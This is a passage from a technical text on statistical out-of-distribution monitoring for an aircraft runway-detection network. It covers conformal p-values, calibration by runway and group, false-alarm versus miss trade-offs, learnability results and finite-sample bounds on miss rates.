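*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives unusual inputs low scores, so it counts the calibration scores at or below the new input's score, $s$. If the score is a distance, unusual inputs score high, and the test counts the calibration scores at or above $s$ instead. In the earlier example, 12 of 1,000 calibration images scored at least as high as the new image, so $u = (12 + 1)/(1000 + 1) = 13/1001$, or 1.3%. The test raises an alarm when $u \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen level.

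To see why this works, sort all $n+1$ scores, including the new one, from most to least unusual, and suppose for now that there are no ties. If the new score is in third place, two calibration scores are more unusual and $u = 3/(n+1)$. In general, $u$ is the new score's place divided by $n+1$. Exchangeability means that reordering the images leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the new score is equally likely to be in any of the $n+1$ places. The test raises an alarm if the place is at most $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, the whole part of $\alpha(n+1)$. Therefore

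$$\Pr(u \le \alpha) = \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

For instance, with four calibration images and $\alpha = 20\%$, the alarm sounds only if the new image is the most unusual of the five, which happens one time in five. Ties can only make alarms rarer, because a calibration image that ties with the new image counts as "at least as unusual" and so raises the p-value.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new image itself. Without it, the false alarm rate can be well above the target when $\alpha$ is low. Suppose engineers have 1,000 calibration images and use the plain share of calibration scores at least as unusual as the new one. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, this test raises an alarm if the new score is among the two most unusual of all 1,001, so its false alarm rate is 0.2%, twice the target. At $\alpha = 0.01\%$, the false alarm rate is 0.1%, ten times the target.

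The proof does not depend on how the score works. Even a random number generator would satisfy the bound, flagging 1% of familiar images and 1% of foggy ones at $\alpha = 1\%$. The bound therefore covers only false alarms, and the test's power to detect unfamiliar images depends on the score.

The score has to treat calibration images and new images alike. If engineers trained the network on the calibration images, those images would probably lie closer to the training features than new familiar images do, and the new images would too often rank among the most unusual. Exchangeability also fails if the calibration images come from one source and the flight images from another, so a threshold set on Google Earth renderings does not guarantee a false-alarm rate for images from a cockpit camera.

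Exchangeability is somewhat weaker than the usual assumption. Hodge and colleagues note that developers often assume training, test and run-time data are all independent draws from one distribution. Images from one camera with an unknown colour cast are not independent, since each one gives information about the cast in the others. They can still be exchangeable, because the cast affects them all the same way.

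### The rate with one calibration set

The probability in the proof is an average over the random choice of both the calibration images and the new image. Bates and colleagues imagine many researchers, each with their own calibration data. The bound holds on average across these researchers, but some will have an unlucky calibration set and too many false alarms. An aircraft manufacturer, like each of these researchers, has one calibration set. Once its engineers have set a threshold, the false alarm rate is fixed and may stay above $\alpha$ for as long as the threshold is in use.

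For continuous scores and independent images, we can work out how far above $\alpha$ it is likely to be. Replace each calibration score by the probability that a familiar image is more unusual than it. These probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The test flags any image more unusual than the $k$-th most unusual calibration image, so the actual false alarm rate $R$ is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers. Its distribution is

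$$R \sim \text{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k), \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad \text{SD}[R] = \sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}}.$$

The DLR team fitted curves from this same family to its image properties, but here the curve follows from the sampling, regardless of what the images look like.

With $n = 1000$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, $k$ is 10. The mean false alarm rate is then about 1.0%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets would give a rate above 1%. Other cases look like this:

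| Calibration images | Level $\alpha$ | $k$ | Standard deviation of the rate | Chance that the rate exceeds $1.5\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.3 points | 7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.1 points | under 0.01% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.01 points | 22% |

The spread relative to the mean is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of calibration images beyond the threshold. Ten thousand calibration images are plenty at a level of 1%, which leaves about 100 beyond the threshold, but very few at 0.01%, which leaves about one.

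Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the formula on photographs of house numbers. They divided about 530,000 photographs into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for 10% false alarms, and measured the actual false-alarm rate on the remaining 520,000 or so. The 53 rates scattered around 10% much as the Beta distribution predicts.

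An engineer who wants assurance about a particular calibration set can use a stricter threshold. With 1,000 calibration images, for example, the test could flag only images more unusual than the fifth most unusual calibration image, instead of the tenth. The actual false-alarm rate would then be below 1% for 97% of calibration sets, but the mean rate would be 0.5% and the test would lose some power.

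This calculation assumes that the engineers choose the place in the ranking before they see the scores. If they pick a threshold after seeing the scores, they need a bound that holds for every threshold at once. Bates and colleagues derive several such bounds by raising the p-values. With 1,000 calibration images and 90% confidence, one of these adjustments raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to about 0.46%. These bounds require the calibration images to be independent as well as exchangeable.

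Published comparisons of scores have the same sampling error. Most report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how often an unfamiliar image gets a more unusual score than a familiar one. With certification in mind, Novello and colleagues recalculated the AUROC of 18 scores so that, with 99% confidence, the false alarm rates used to calculate it were not understated. This typically lowered the AUROC by one to two percentage points. On one test, a nearest-neighbour score fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. The leading scores often differ by less than that. The correction also covers only the sampling error in the familiar images, although the unfamiliar images are a finite sample too, drawn from sources the researchers chose.

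### The smallest possible level

The smallest possible value of $u$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a test at level $\alpha$ needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration examples. That is 99 for a level of 1% and 9,999 for $10^{-4}$. With fewer examples, $k$ is zero and the test never raises an alarm, even on out-of-distribution inputs.

There are good reasons to want a level as low as $10^{-4}$. At six images a second, a test at 1% raises an average of 216 false alarms per hour of familiar images, and a test at $10^{-4}$ about two. (The average is the same even if the alarms come in clusters, as they probably will, since successive frames are so alike.)

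With exactly 9,999 calibration images, however, the threshold is the score of the single most unusual image, so one badly exposed frame could determine it. There is a 37% chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds $10^{-4}$ and a 5% chance that it exceeds $3 \times 10^{-4}$. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most $10^{-4}$, the engineers would need about 30,000 independent images. The images in LARD 2.0 are not independent, so having about 110,000 of them does not by itself meet this requirement.

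### Counting runways instead of images

Dario and colleagues split their LARD images by runway, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. Images of the same runway share its asphalt, markings and surrounding fields, so a random split would have put images very similar to the training images in the validation set and made the network look better than it was.

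The resemblance also undermines the ranking argument. Suppose a calibration set has the same make-up as that training set, with 6,410 images of 22 runways, and the aircraft approaches a 23rd. As an extreme case, suppose all images of a runway have the same score. The new runway has a 1 in 23 chance of being the most unusual. If it is, no calibration image is as unusual, so all its images get a p-value of $1/6411$, or 0.016%, and a test at a nominal level of 0.1% flags every one. The test's false alarm rate on new runways is thus 4.3%, more than 40 times the nominal level, and all the alarms occur on the most unusual runway.

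Real scores vary within a runway, so the actual problem is less severe, but how much less depends on the score. A method from Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, avoids having to know. Their example is a study that samples classrooms and then several children in each classroom. They assume that the classrooms are exchangeable with one another, and that the children within each classroom are too, and they give every classroom the same total weight regardless of its size. The method produces prediction intervals, but the same weights give a p-value for $K$ calibration runways:

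$$u = \frac{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j}{K+1},$$

where $q_j$ is the share of runway $j$'s images that are at least as unusual as the new one. Suppose half the images of one runway are at least as unusual as the new image, and no images of the other 21 are. Then $u = 1.5/23$, or 6.5%. If the new image is more unusual than all of them, $u = 1/23$, or 4.3%. This is the smallest possible p-value with 22 runways, and a thousand more images of each runway would not lower it. A test at 1% could therefore never raise an alarm.

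With the five validation runways, the smallest possible p-value would be even larger, at 1/6, or 17%. The 79 runways in the test set used by Dario and colleagues give 1/80, or 1.25%, which is slightly too large for a 1% test. The roughly 130 airports that LARD 2.0 reserves for testing would be enough for a 1% test if each airport counts as one unit. A test at the $10^{-4}$ level would need 9,999 runways.

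This may be too pessimistic, because it allows for the possibility that images of the same runway are practically identical. Engineers could instead estimate how strongly the images are related. If exceeding the threshold has a correlation of 0.1 between images of the same runway, the 6,410 images estimate the false-alarm rate about as precisely as 213 independent images would. This calculation is reasonable, but it depends on a correlation that is hard to estimate from 22 runways and few images beyond the threshold. It also loses the main advantage of the conformal method, which is that the bound needs no model of the scores.

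The calibration runways also have to be like a random sample of the runways the aircraft will use. Counting runways doesn't make them exchangeable in this way. If the calibration set consists of large airports and the aircraft mostly visits small airfields, the bound doesn't apply. The monitor that Dario and colleagues tested, which flagged 19% of uncorrupted images, had limits based on 22 runways and was applied to 79 different ones. Since the images in an approach come in order of distance, the bound applies to an image picked at random from the approach, not specifically to the last image before landing.

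### Averages that hide groups

An aircraft based at an unusual-looking runway may get false alarms on every approach, even if the average false-alarm rate over all runways is 1%. False alarms can also be concentrated in any other condition that affects the score. For example, if 5% of images come from the last part of the approach, a test that flags 20% of these images and none of the others has an average false-alarm rate of 1%.

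The remedy is to rank each new image only against calibration images from its own group. The ranking proof then applies within each group, so each group's false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. But each group needs its own $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration images.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, apply this idea to object detectors. They use everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) and driving scenes (BDD100K), not aviation images. A detector trained on a fixed list of classes may draw a box around a giraffe and label it a horse. For each box, they test the null hypothesis that the object belongs to one of the detector's classes. They sort the boxes into eight groups, by four sizes and by whether the box touches the border of the image. Their score is a Mahalanobis distance computed from the detector's features inside the box,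 adjusted for the remaining effect of size within each group.

A toy example in the paper shows that grouping can also increase power. Half the boxes are small and half are large. For familiar objects, the distance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones. For unfamiliar objects, both means are 2 higher. A single threshold that flags 5% of familiar boxes is 11.28. It flags 10% of the small familiar boxes and almost none of the large ones. It also misses almost all the large unfamiliar objects, whose distances are around 2, so its overall power is 38%. A separate threshold for each size gives a false alarm rate of 5% in both groups and raises the power to 64%. The AUROC rises from 71% to 92%, although the score itself is the same.

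The paper proves two propositions about false alarms. The first is the ranking bound within a group: if a familiar box's score is exchangeable with the reference scores of its group, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. (The reference scores play the role of calibration scores.) The second allows for references that are not exchangeable with new boxes. Let $G(t)$ be the probability that a familiar box in the group has a score more unusual than $t$, and let $\hat F(t)$ be the share of reference scores more unusual than $t$. Then

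$$\Pr(\text{false alarm in the group}) \le \alpha + \delta, \qquad \delta = \sup_t \big(G(t) - \hat F(t)\big),$$

where $t$ ranges over the unusual end of the scores, up to the threshold for the highest level of interest. This second bound is always true, but nobody knows $G$ exactly, so engineers have to estimate $\delta$ from fresh familiar data. It gives them something to measure where the first proposition has only an assumption.

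Lee, Park and Kang need the second proposition because their reference boxes come from images on which the detector was trained. They estimated $\delta$ on separate validation images for levels up to 10%. With a detector called Faster R-CNN and one ranking for all boxes, the largest excess over the chosen level in any group was 27.0 percentage points on PASCAL-VOC and 49.1 on BDD100K. Ranking within groups reduced it to 3.0 and 5.2 points. The false alarm rates at a level of 5% show the same improvement:

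| Data | One ranking for all boxes | Ranking within groups |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 0.05% to 20.1% | 0.8% to 7.5% |
| BDD100K | 0.0% to 36.6% | 2.6% to 5.8% |

Each cell gives the lowest and highest rate among the eight groups. The 7.5% comes from a group with 362 reference boxes, and a deviation of that size is within the range expected from the Beta distribution and the limited number of validation boxes. That range is calculated as if boxes in the same image were independent. Because they are not, the expected range would be wider.

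The false alarm rates of common scores also varied between groups. With thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar boxes overall, the energy score flagged 53% in its worst group on BDD100K, and a nearest-neighbour score flagged 23% in its worst. The choice of groups also matters. Grouping by size alone left one group on BDD100K with a false alarm rate of 36%, which fell only when boxes were also grouped by border contact. Two groups on BDD100K had only 68 and 97 reference boxes, too few for the test ever to raise an alarm at a level of 1%.

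Grouping can also discard evidence. With another detector, Deformable DETR, ranking within groups lowered the AUROC on BDD100K from 95.8% to 94.4%. Only 2.7% of the familiar boxes touched the image border, compared with about a third of the unfamiliar ones, so border contact was a sign of an unfamiliar object. The test loses this evidence when it compares border boxes only with other border boxes. For the same reason, grouping runway images by brightness will make it harder to detect images that are too dark.

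### A runway that grows during the approach

Distance from the runway is a natural way to group images in a landing system. Between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles, the limits of the Daedalean system, the runway's width in the image grows nearly sevenfold, its markings become visible, and the surrounding fields move out of the picture. A score based on the network's features probably changes too. If familiar images score higher close to the runway, a single threshold puts most of the false alarms in the last seconds before landing, when the pilot has the least time to respond. If they score higher far away, the threshold is too lenient near the ground, and the test may accept unfamiliar images there.

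Engineers could divide the approach into distance bands and rank each image within its band. They could get the distance from satellite navigation or use the size of the detected runway as a proxy. The bound still holds with the detected size, as long as the same rule sorts calibration images and new ones. The test may lose power, though, because a detector that mistakes a road for a runway may also put the image in the wrong band.

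The bands can't be arbitrarily narrow. Lee, Barber and Willett cite proofs that, without further assumptions, prediction intervals with a similar guarantee at every exact value of a continuous quantity would have to be infinitely wide. Each band must also contain enough calibration examples, counted here as runways. Every complete approach passes through all the bands, so the same 99 runways could support a 1% test in each band. Grouping by type of runway requires more runways because each runway belongs to only one type. If the 130 airports in the LARD 2.0 test set were divided equally into two types, each would have 65, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/66, or about 1.5%.

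## Choosing a threshold: false alarms against missed inputs

A bound on the false alarm rate does not limit how many out-of-distribution inputs a monitor misses. A threshold at which the monitor never raises an alarm produces no false alarms but misses every such input. A useful threshold lies between that setting and one at which the monitor always raises an alarm, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other. Published figures for the 2021 FAA–Daedalean landing system show this trade-off at three thresholds. Newer designs use other scores but face the same trade-off.

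### The score in the 2021 landing system

The monitor checks the input of the system's second network, which estimates the six numbers that define the runway's outline. Four copies of this network, with different random starting values in training, process every crop. Copy $m$ outputs a list $\hat\gamma_m$ of six estimates and a covariance matrix $V_m$, which contains the uncertainty it attaches to them. The system combines the four outputs into

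$$V(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} V_m(x) + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} (\hat\gamma_m-\bar\gamma)(\hat\gamma_m-\bar\gamma)^\top,$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the mean of the four lists. The first sum averages the uncertainties of the individual copies, and the second measures how much the copies disagree.

Some of the six numbers are in pixels and others are angles, so Balduzzi and colleagues rescale the entries before they reduce the matrix to a single number. If $\bar\sigma_i^2$ is the average variance of the $i$-th number over the training images, the score is

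$$s(x) = \left\lVert \left(\frac{V_{ij}(x)}{\bar\sigma_i\,\bar\sigma_j}\right)_{1\le i,j\le 6} \right\rVert.$$

The score is the 2-norm of the covariance matrix, which equals the variance in the most uncertain direction. The score is therefore high even if only one number is very uncertain.

An image can get a high score because each copy is uncertain of its own estimate or because the copies disagree. If each copy gives its estimate a variance of 5 and all four copies agree, as they might on a distant runway that covers only a few pixels, the combined variance is 5. If each copy gives a variance of only 1 but the estimates are 38, 38, 42 and 42 pixels, their spread adds 4, so the combined variance is again 5. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their score may flag images that are merely hard to read, and they mention scoring by disagreement alone as an alternative.

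Only crops that contain a runway are valid inputs to this network, so the most important unfamiliar inputs are crops in which the detector has drawn a box around something else. The team collected a set of such false detections in flight. The scores of these detections were clearly separated from those of the validation images, though with some overlap.

The team expresses thresholds as multiples of $q_{99}$, the 99th percentile of the scores on the training images. A threshold of $q_{99}$ flags 1% of those images. The percentile works even if the uncertainties are wrong by a constant factor, which is useful because the ensemble's uncertainties were too large. Valentin and colleagues' 2025 system takes its threshold from a chi-squared distribution instead, so its false alarm rate matches the intended rate only if the network's uncertainties match its actual errors.

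### Which class counts as positive

Balduzzi and colleagues report the monitor's precision and recall, and the positive class in these figures must be the images accepted as in-distribution, because the published recall rises with the threshold, from 0.953 to 0.991. Their text, however, defines a false positive as an in-distribution input that the monitor flags. Under that definition, positive would mean "flagged as out-of-distribution", and recall would be the share of false detections that the monitor catches, which cannot increase as the threshold rises.

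The size of the numbers supports this reading. A threshold of 1.06 times $q_{99}$ should give slightly under 1% false alarms, and a recall of 0.991 corresponds to 0.9%. The list of figures also labels the examples of false alarms "false negative", which is correct if acceptance is positive, but the caption under the same figure calls them false positives. At the chosen threshold, 96.4% is the share of runway images that the monitor accepted, although the text presents it as the share of false detections that the monitor caught.

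One minus the recall is then the false alarm rate, and one minus the precision is the share of accepted images that were false detections. The last two columns of the table follow from the published figures:

| Threshold, as a multiple of $q_{99}$ | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate | Missed inputs per 1,000 runway images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.953 | 0.991 | 4.7% | 9 |
| 0.66 | 0.964 | 0.986 | 3.6% | 14 |
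| 1.06 | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.9% | 140 |

At a threshold of 0.66, for example, the monitor accepts 964 of 1,000 runway images. These make up 98.6% of everything it accepts, so it also accepts about 14 false detections.

The miss rate depends on how many false detections the test contained per runway image, but the table gives an upper bound. At the highest threshold, the monitor accepted 140 false detections per 1,000 runway images, so the test must have contained at least that many. At a threshold of 0.66, it accepted 14 per 1,000, so the miss rate there was at most about 10%, and the power against false detections was at least about 90%.

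The team chose 0.66 because it maximises the product of precision and recall. The threshold this rule selects depends on the mix of cases in the test. If false detections were a hundred times rarer relative to runway images in flight than in the test, the product would be 0.964 at 0.66 and 0.990 at 1.06, so the rule would favour the higher threshold. The team had also postponed collecting a separate test set, so it used the same images to choose the threshold and to calculate the reported figures.

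The false alarms were images of runways that were hard to see, very far away or very close, at the boundary of the operating conditions. Such false alarms are expected from a score that includes each copy's own uncertainty. The software enlarges a detector box 10 pixels wide to a crop 30 pixels wide, then stretches the crop more than fourfold to fill 128 pixels without adding detail. Lowering the threshold therefore shortens the distance at which the system can start to give guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues describe 0.66 as a compromise between this range and robustness to false detections.

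### The trade-off curve

A plot of the power against the false alarm rate, with one point for every possible threshold, is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Suppose a score follows a bell curve on familiar images and the same curve, shifted up by three standard deviations, on images from one unfamiliar source. The curve then passes through these points:

| False alarm rate | Power |
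|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 24% |

At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, this score misses three quarters of the unfamiliar images. Changing the threshold only trades false alarms against missed images. Catching more unfamiliar images at the same false alarm rate requires a score that better separates them from familiar ones.

Where to stop on the curve depends on how common unfamiliar images are and how much each error costs. Let $\pi$ be the share of unfamiliar images, $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ the densities of the score on familiar and unfamiliar images, and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the costs of a false alarm and a missed input. An image with score $t$ is worth flagging if

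$$\frac{q(t)}{p(t)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the right-hand side is about 10. With the score above, the best threshold then has a false-alarm rate of 1.2% and a power of 77%. If a miss is 100,000 times as harmful, the best threshold has a false-alarm rate of 23% and a power of 99%. The harm from each error depends on what the aircraft does after an alarm, so the score's properties alone cannot justify a threshold.

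### How much an alarm proves

The same quantities determine what an alarm says about a single image. In terms of odds, meaning the probability that an image is out-of-distribution divided by the probability that it is not,

$$\text{odds after an alarm} = \frac{\text{power}}{\text{false alarm rate}} \times \text{odds before}.$$

Suppose one image in 10,000 is out-of-distribution, the false alarm rate is 1%, and the power is 95%. An alarm multiplies the odds that an image is out-of-distribution by $0.95/0.01 = 95$, which is strong evidence by most standards. But this raises the odds only from 1:9,999 to 95:9,999, a probability of 0.94%. Among ten million images, the monitor would flag 950 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones along with 99,990 familiar ones.

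If there is no alarm, the factor is $0.05/0.99$, or about 0.05, and the probability that the image is unfamiliar falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 198,000. Most of the confidence that an image is familiar when there is no alarm comes from the assumption that unfamiliar images are rare. If half of all images were unfamiliar, the probability without an alarm would still be almost 5%.

Lowering the false alarm rate makes each alarm stronger evidence but reduces the test's power. If the rate falls to 0.01% and the power to 60%, an alarm multiplies the odds that the input is out of distribution by 6,000 and raises the probability to 37.5%. The absence of an alarm becomes weaker evidence, because it now lowers those odds only to 40% of their previous value.

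Unfamiliar images may come from several sources in flight. Suppose half are false detections, against which the test has 95% power, and half come from a smeared lens, against which it has 8% power. The average power is then 51.5%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an alarm still multiplies the odds that an image is unfamiliar by about 50, but the absence of an alarm only halves them.

### Where the rate of unfamiliar inputs could come from

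The figure of one in 10,000 was an assumption, and engineers need evidence for such a figure. When the unfamiliar crops are false detections, engineers can measure their rate by counting in flight recordings how often the detector and its tracking software pass something other than a runway to the second network. This rate depends on the detector's own confidence threshold. Lowering that threshold finds more runways but also produces more false detections, so engineers need to choose the two thresholds together.

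Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish tracks that form when spurious detections line up by chance from tracks that follow a real object, such as a stretch of road. An average rate describes the chance tracks reasonably well, but it may be misleading for the road, because an aircraft that passes it on every approach could receive the same false detection every time.

Engineers could estimate the rate of fog at the intended airports from weather records, and the rate of dirty or faulty cameras from maintenance records. For conditions that nobody has thought of, they can only repeat the calculation with a range of assumed rates and check whether the conclusion changes.

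### Images that every test accepts

Even a measured false-alarm rate is of little use without the test's power, and no single value of the power holds for all unfamiliar sources. A test has zero power against a source that produces only images the test accepts. One such source is ordinary approaches with every flagged image removed, which would be harmless. Another is a camera frozen on a clear, accepted image of a runway while the aircraft moves further and further from the position shown.

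A camera frozen on one image goes undetected only if the test's threshold lets that image through. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that, for any score, there are unfamiliar sources against which the test's power equals its false alarm rate at every threshold. These sources produce the same distribution of scores as the familiar source, but from a different distribution of images. The proof assumes that the test is applied to one image at a time and that the score does not completely identify the image, which is true whenever many images share a score. The result does not depend on a shortage of data, and applies even to a score based on perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution.

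For example, suppose only ten images are possible. Eight have a probability of 12% each and two have 2% each, and the test flags the two rare ones, so its false alarm rate is 4%. Now take a source that produces only two images: one of the common ones 96% of the time and one of the rare ones 4% of the time. This source is very different from the original, but it produces the same scores equally often, so the test flags 4% of its images too.

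Changing the score changes which inputs the test misses. Suppose the brightness of familiar images follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A test that flags anything more than 1.96 from the mean has a 5% false alarm rate and detects very dark images, but it flags almost none of the images from a camera fault that holds brightness within a few tenths of the mean. A test that flags only values within 0.063 of the mean also has a 5% false alarm rate. If brightness under the fault follows a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, this second test flags 47% of the faulty images, but it accepts every very dark image.

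These examples prove that undetectable sources exist, but they don't show that fog or a river is one of them. The theorem matters for an aircraft only if the sources it constructs resemble something that could reach the camera. The frozen picture does, but most of the others probably don't.

### Errors that no score can avoid

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a test must make some errors whenever the familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce some of the same images, as is presumably the case with light haze. If the two sources shared no images, perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution would be enough to separate them, because every unfamiliar image would have zero density under that distribution.

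Zhang and colleagues use this distinction to dispute the usual explanation, illustrated earlier with uniform grey, for the high densities that generative models gave to pictures of house numbers. They argue that no number of photographs of animals and vehicles would include a house number, so its true density should be zero and the high value is an error of the model. On this view, missing a river with two bridges is also a failure of the score, which better modelling could in principle correct, but some haze would be missed however good the model was.

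### The results from learning theory

Zhang and colleagues take the score as given. One might hope instead for a learning procedure that finds a good test for whatever unfamiliar source turns up, provided it gets enough familiar data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, investigate when this is possible, extending their conference paper of 2022, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*

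In their setting, an algorithm $\mathbf A$ receives a set $S$ of $n$ labelled in-distribution examples and no out-of-distribution ones. It returns a classifier that assigns each new input either to a known class or to a single class for everything unfamiliar. The risk $R_D$ is the classifier's average loss on a mixture $D$ of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Out-of-distribution detection is learnable if there is an algorithm with

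$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(\mathbf A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n) \quad\text{for every mixture } D \text{ under consideration},$$

where $h$ ranges over the classifiers the algorithm may return and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In ordinary supervised learning, guarantees of this form can hold for every distribution. Here they cannot, mainly because the training data are the same whichever unfamiliar source will turn up later. Suppose an image with slight haze is rare in one unfamiliar source and very common in another. The best test for the first source may accept this image, while the best test for the second rejects it. The algorithm cannot return both.

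Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if every mixture is allowed, including those in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. If overlap is ruled out, detection with fully connected neural networks, a basic type of network, is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition only formally, because a colour crop of 128 by 128 pixels has $256^{49152}$ possible values, a number with more than 118,000 digits.

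The positive results need further restrictions. Fang and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for learnability when there are finitely many in-distribution sources. They also conclude that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. That result is more likely to apply to a photograph of a kitchen than to a road that looks like a runway. Overall, they conclude that one should not expect an algorithm that works everywhere.

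*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) argues that the definition is too strict because it requires one rate $\varepsilon(n)$ for all mixtures. If the amount of data needed can vary by mixture, several of the negative results become positive. In those cases more data eventually helps, but an engineer who doesn't know the unfamiliar source still can't tell how many images are enough.

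### Testing against named sources

The theorems still allow a narrower task, in which engineers name a source of unfamiliar inputs, such as fog with a visibility of 2 kilometres at the intended airports, and measure a test's power against it. Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion from their theorem and argue that comparisons between scores mean little until everyone agrees on which unfamiliar sources to use.

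Naming a source also allows a better score. Let $p$ be the density of familiar images and $q$ the density of images from the named source. Neyman and Pearson showed that a test that flags images with a high ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is at least as likely to detect an image from this source as any other test with the same false alarm rate. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik recommend such ratios as the principled approach, with a substitute for $q$ when the real source is unknown.

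Under their advice, the hard part becomes choosing the stand-in. Several methods use perturbed training images as the stand-in, and Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that these methods fail on certain other sets of unfamiliar images. Evaluations have the same weakness if they use the same unfamiliar images to set up a detector and to test it. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) uses one source of unfamiliar images for set-up and another for testing. Under this procedure, the detectors of the time performed close to random guessing on realistic, high-dimensional images. The landing system's threshold has not been tested this way, because false detections were used both to choose and to evaluate it.

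A list of sources can start with the causes of change that Hodge and colleagues describe. These include camera faults, unexpected weather, software errors (such as a module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit), and biased sampling, which leaves some conditions out of the development data because they are too expensive or dangerous to record. Biased sampling is hard to test for because the same conditions are just as expensive or dangerous to record for the monitor's test set.

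Many sources of out-of-distribution inputs vary in severity, and a monitor does not always detect the more severe cases more often. In the runway experiments of Dario and colleagues, the monitor flagged medium frosted blur no more often than mild. Testing only the mildest condition of interest therefore does not establish that the monitor will catch anything worse. A claim about a whole range of conditions needs measurements at several points in the range and should use the lowest power among them.

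### Deliberately crafted inputs

A test's measured power is its average detection rate over the images that a source happens to produce. If a test detects 99.9% of the images from some source, it still misses one in a thousand. Weather or dirt produces such an image only by chance, but an attacker can search for one. To mislead the landing system, the attacker needs only a single image, or a single arrangement of markings on the ground, that the monitor accepts and the network misreads, and can discard every attempt that raises an alarm.

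Crafted inputs are therefore the practical counterpart of a source that produces only images the detector accepts. A large set of natural examples cannot bound the miss rate for crafted inputs, because crafted inputs are not random draws from the same source. A set of known attacks covers only the methods used to produce it. Protection has to come at least partly from outside the detector, for example from an independent sensor that the attacker would have to deceive at the same time.

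### What a finite test set proves

Suppose engineers have named a source and collected $n$ independent images from it, and the monitor flags them all. If the true miss rate is $\beta$, the probability of this result is $(1-\beta)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $\beta$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$\beta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 300$ with no misses, the bound is 0.99%. If the true miss rate were 1% or higher, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 images would be less than 5%. With one miss among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and with two, to about 2.1%. To support a bound of 1%, the engineers would need 473 images if there were one miss and 628 if there were two. They have to fix the number of images in advance, because a team that keeps adding images until the result looks good no longer has 95% confidence in the bound.

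The bound applies only to the source that supplied the images. If the 300 images include 30 from each of ten sources, the bound applies to an equal mixture of the ten. For any one source, 30 images without a miss show only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 9.5%. To be 95% confident that all ten miss rates are below 1%, the engineers need about 530 images from each source without a miss, using a simple correction for making ten claims at once.

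Independence is usually the hardest condition to meet. At six images a second, 300 images cover 50 seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues found that their network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds within an approach. If the scores behave similarly, the 300 images provide only about as much evidence as 17 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 16%. Even this is optimistic if all the images come from the same foggy morning, because the test then covers only one instance of fog.

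Rendering software can supply any number of independent examples, but the resulting bound on the miss rate applies only to images from that software. In the driving experiments of Keser and colleagues, a million more images with artificial raindrops would have narrowed the bound without revealing any of the misses in real rain.

### What AUROC and FPR95 leave out

Papers rarely report the power at one justified threshold. They mostly report the AUROC, the area under the trade-off curve, which averages the power over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Another measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Most papers call in-distribution images positive, which makes FPR95 the miss rate at 5% false alarms. Under the opposite convention, it is the false alarm rate at 95% power, so readers have to check which convention a paper uses, as with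 the recall of the landing system.

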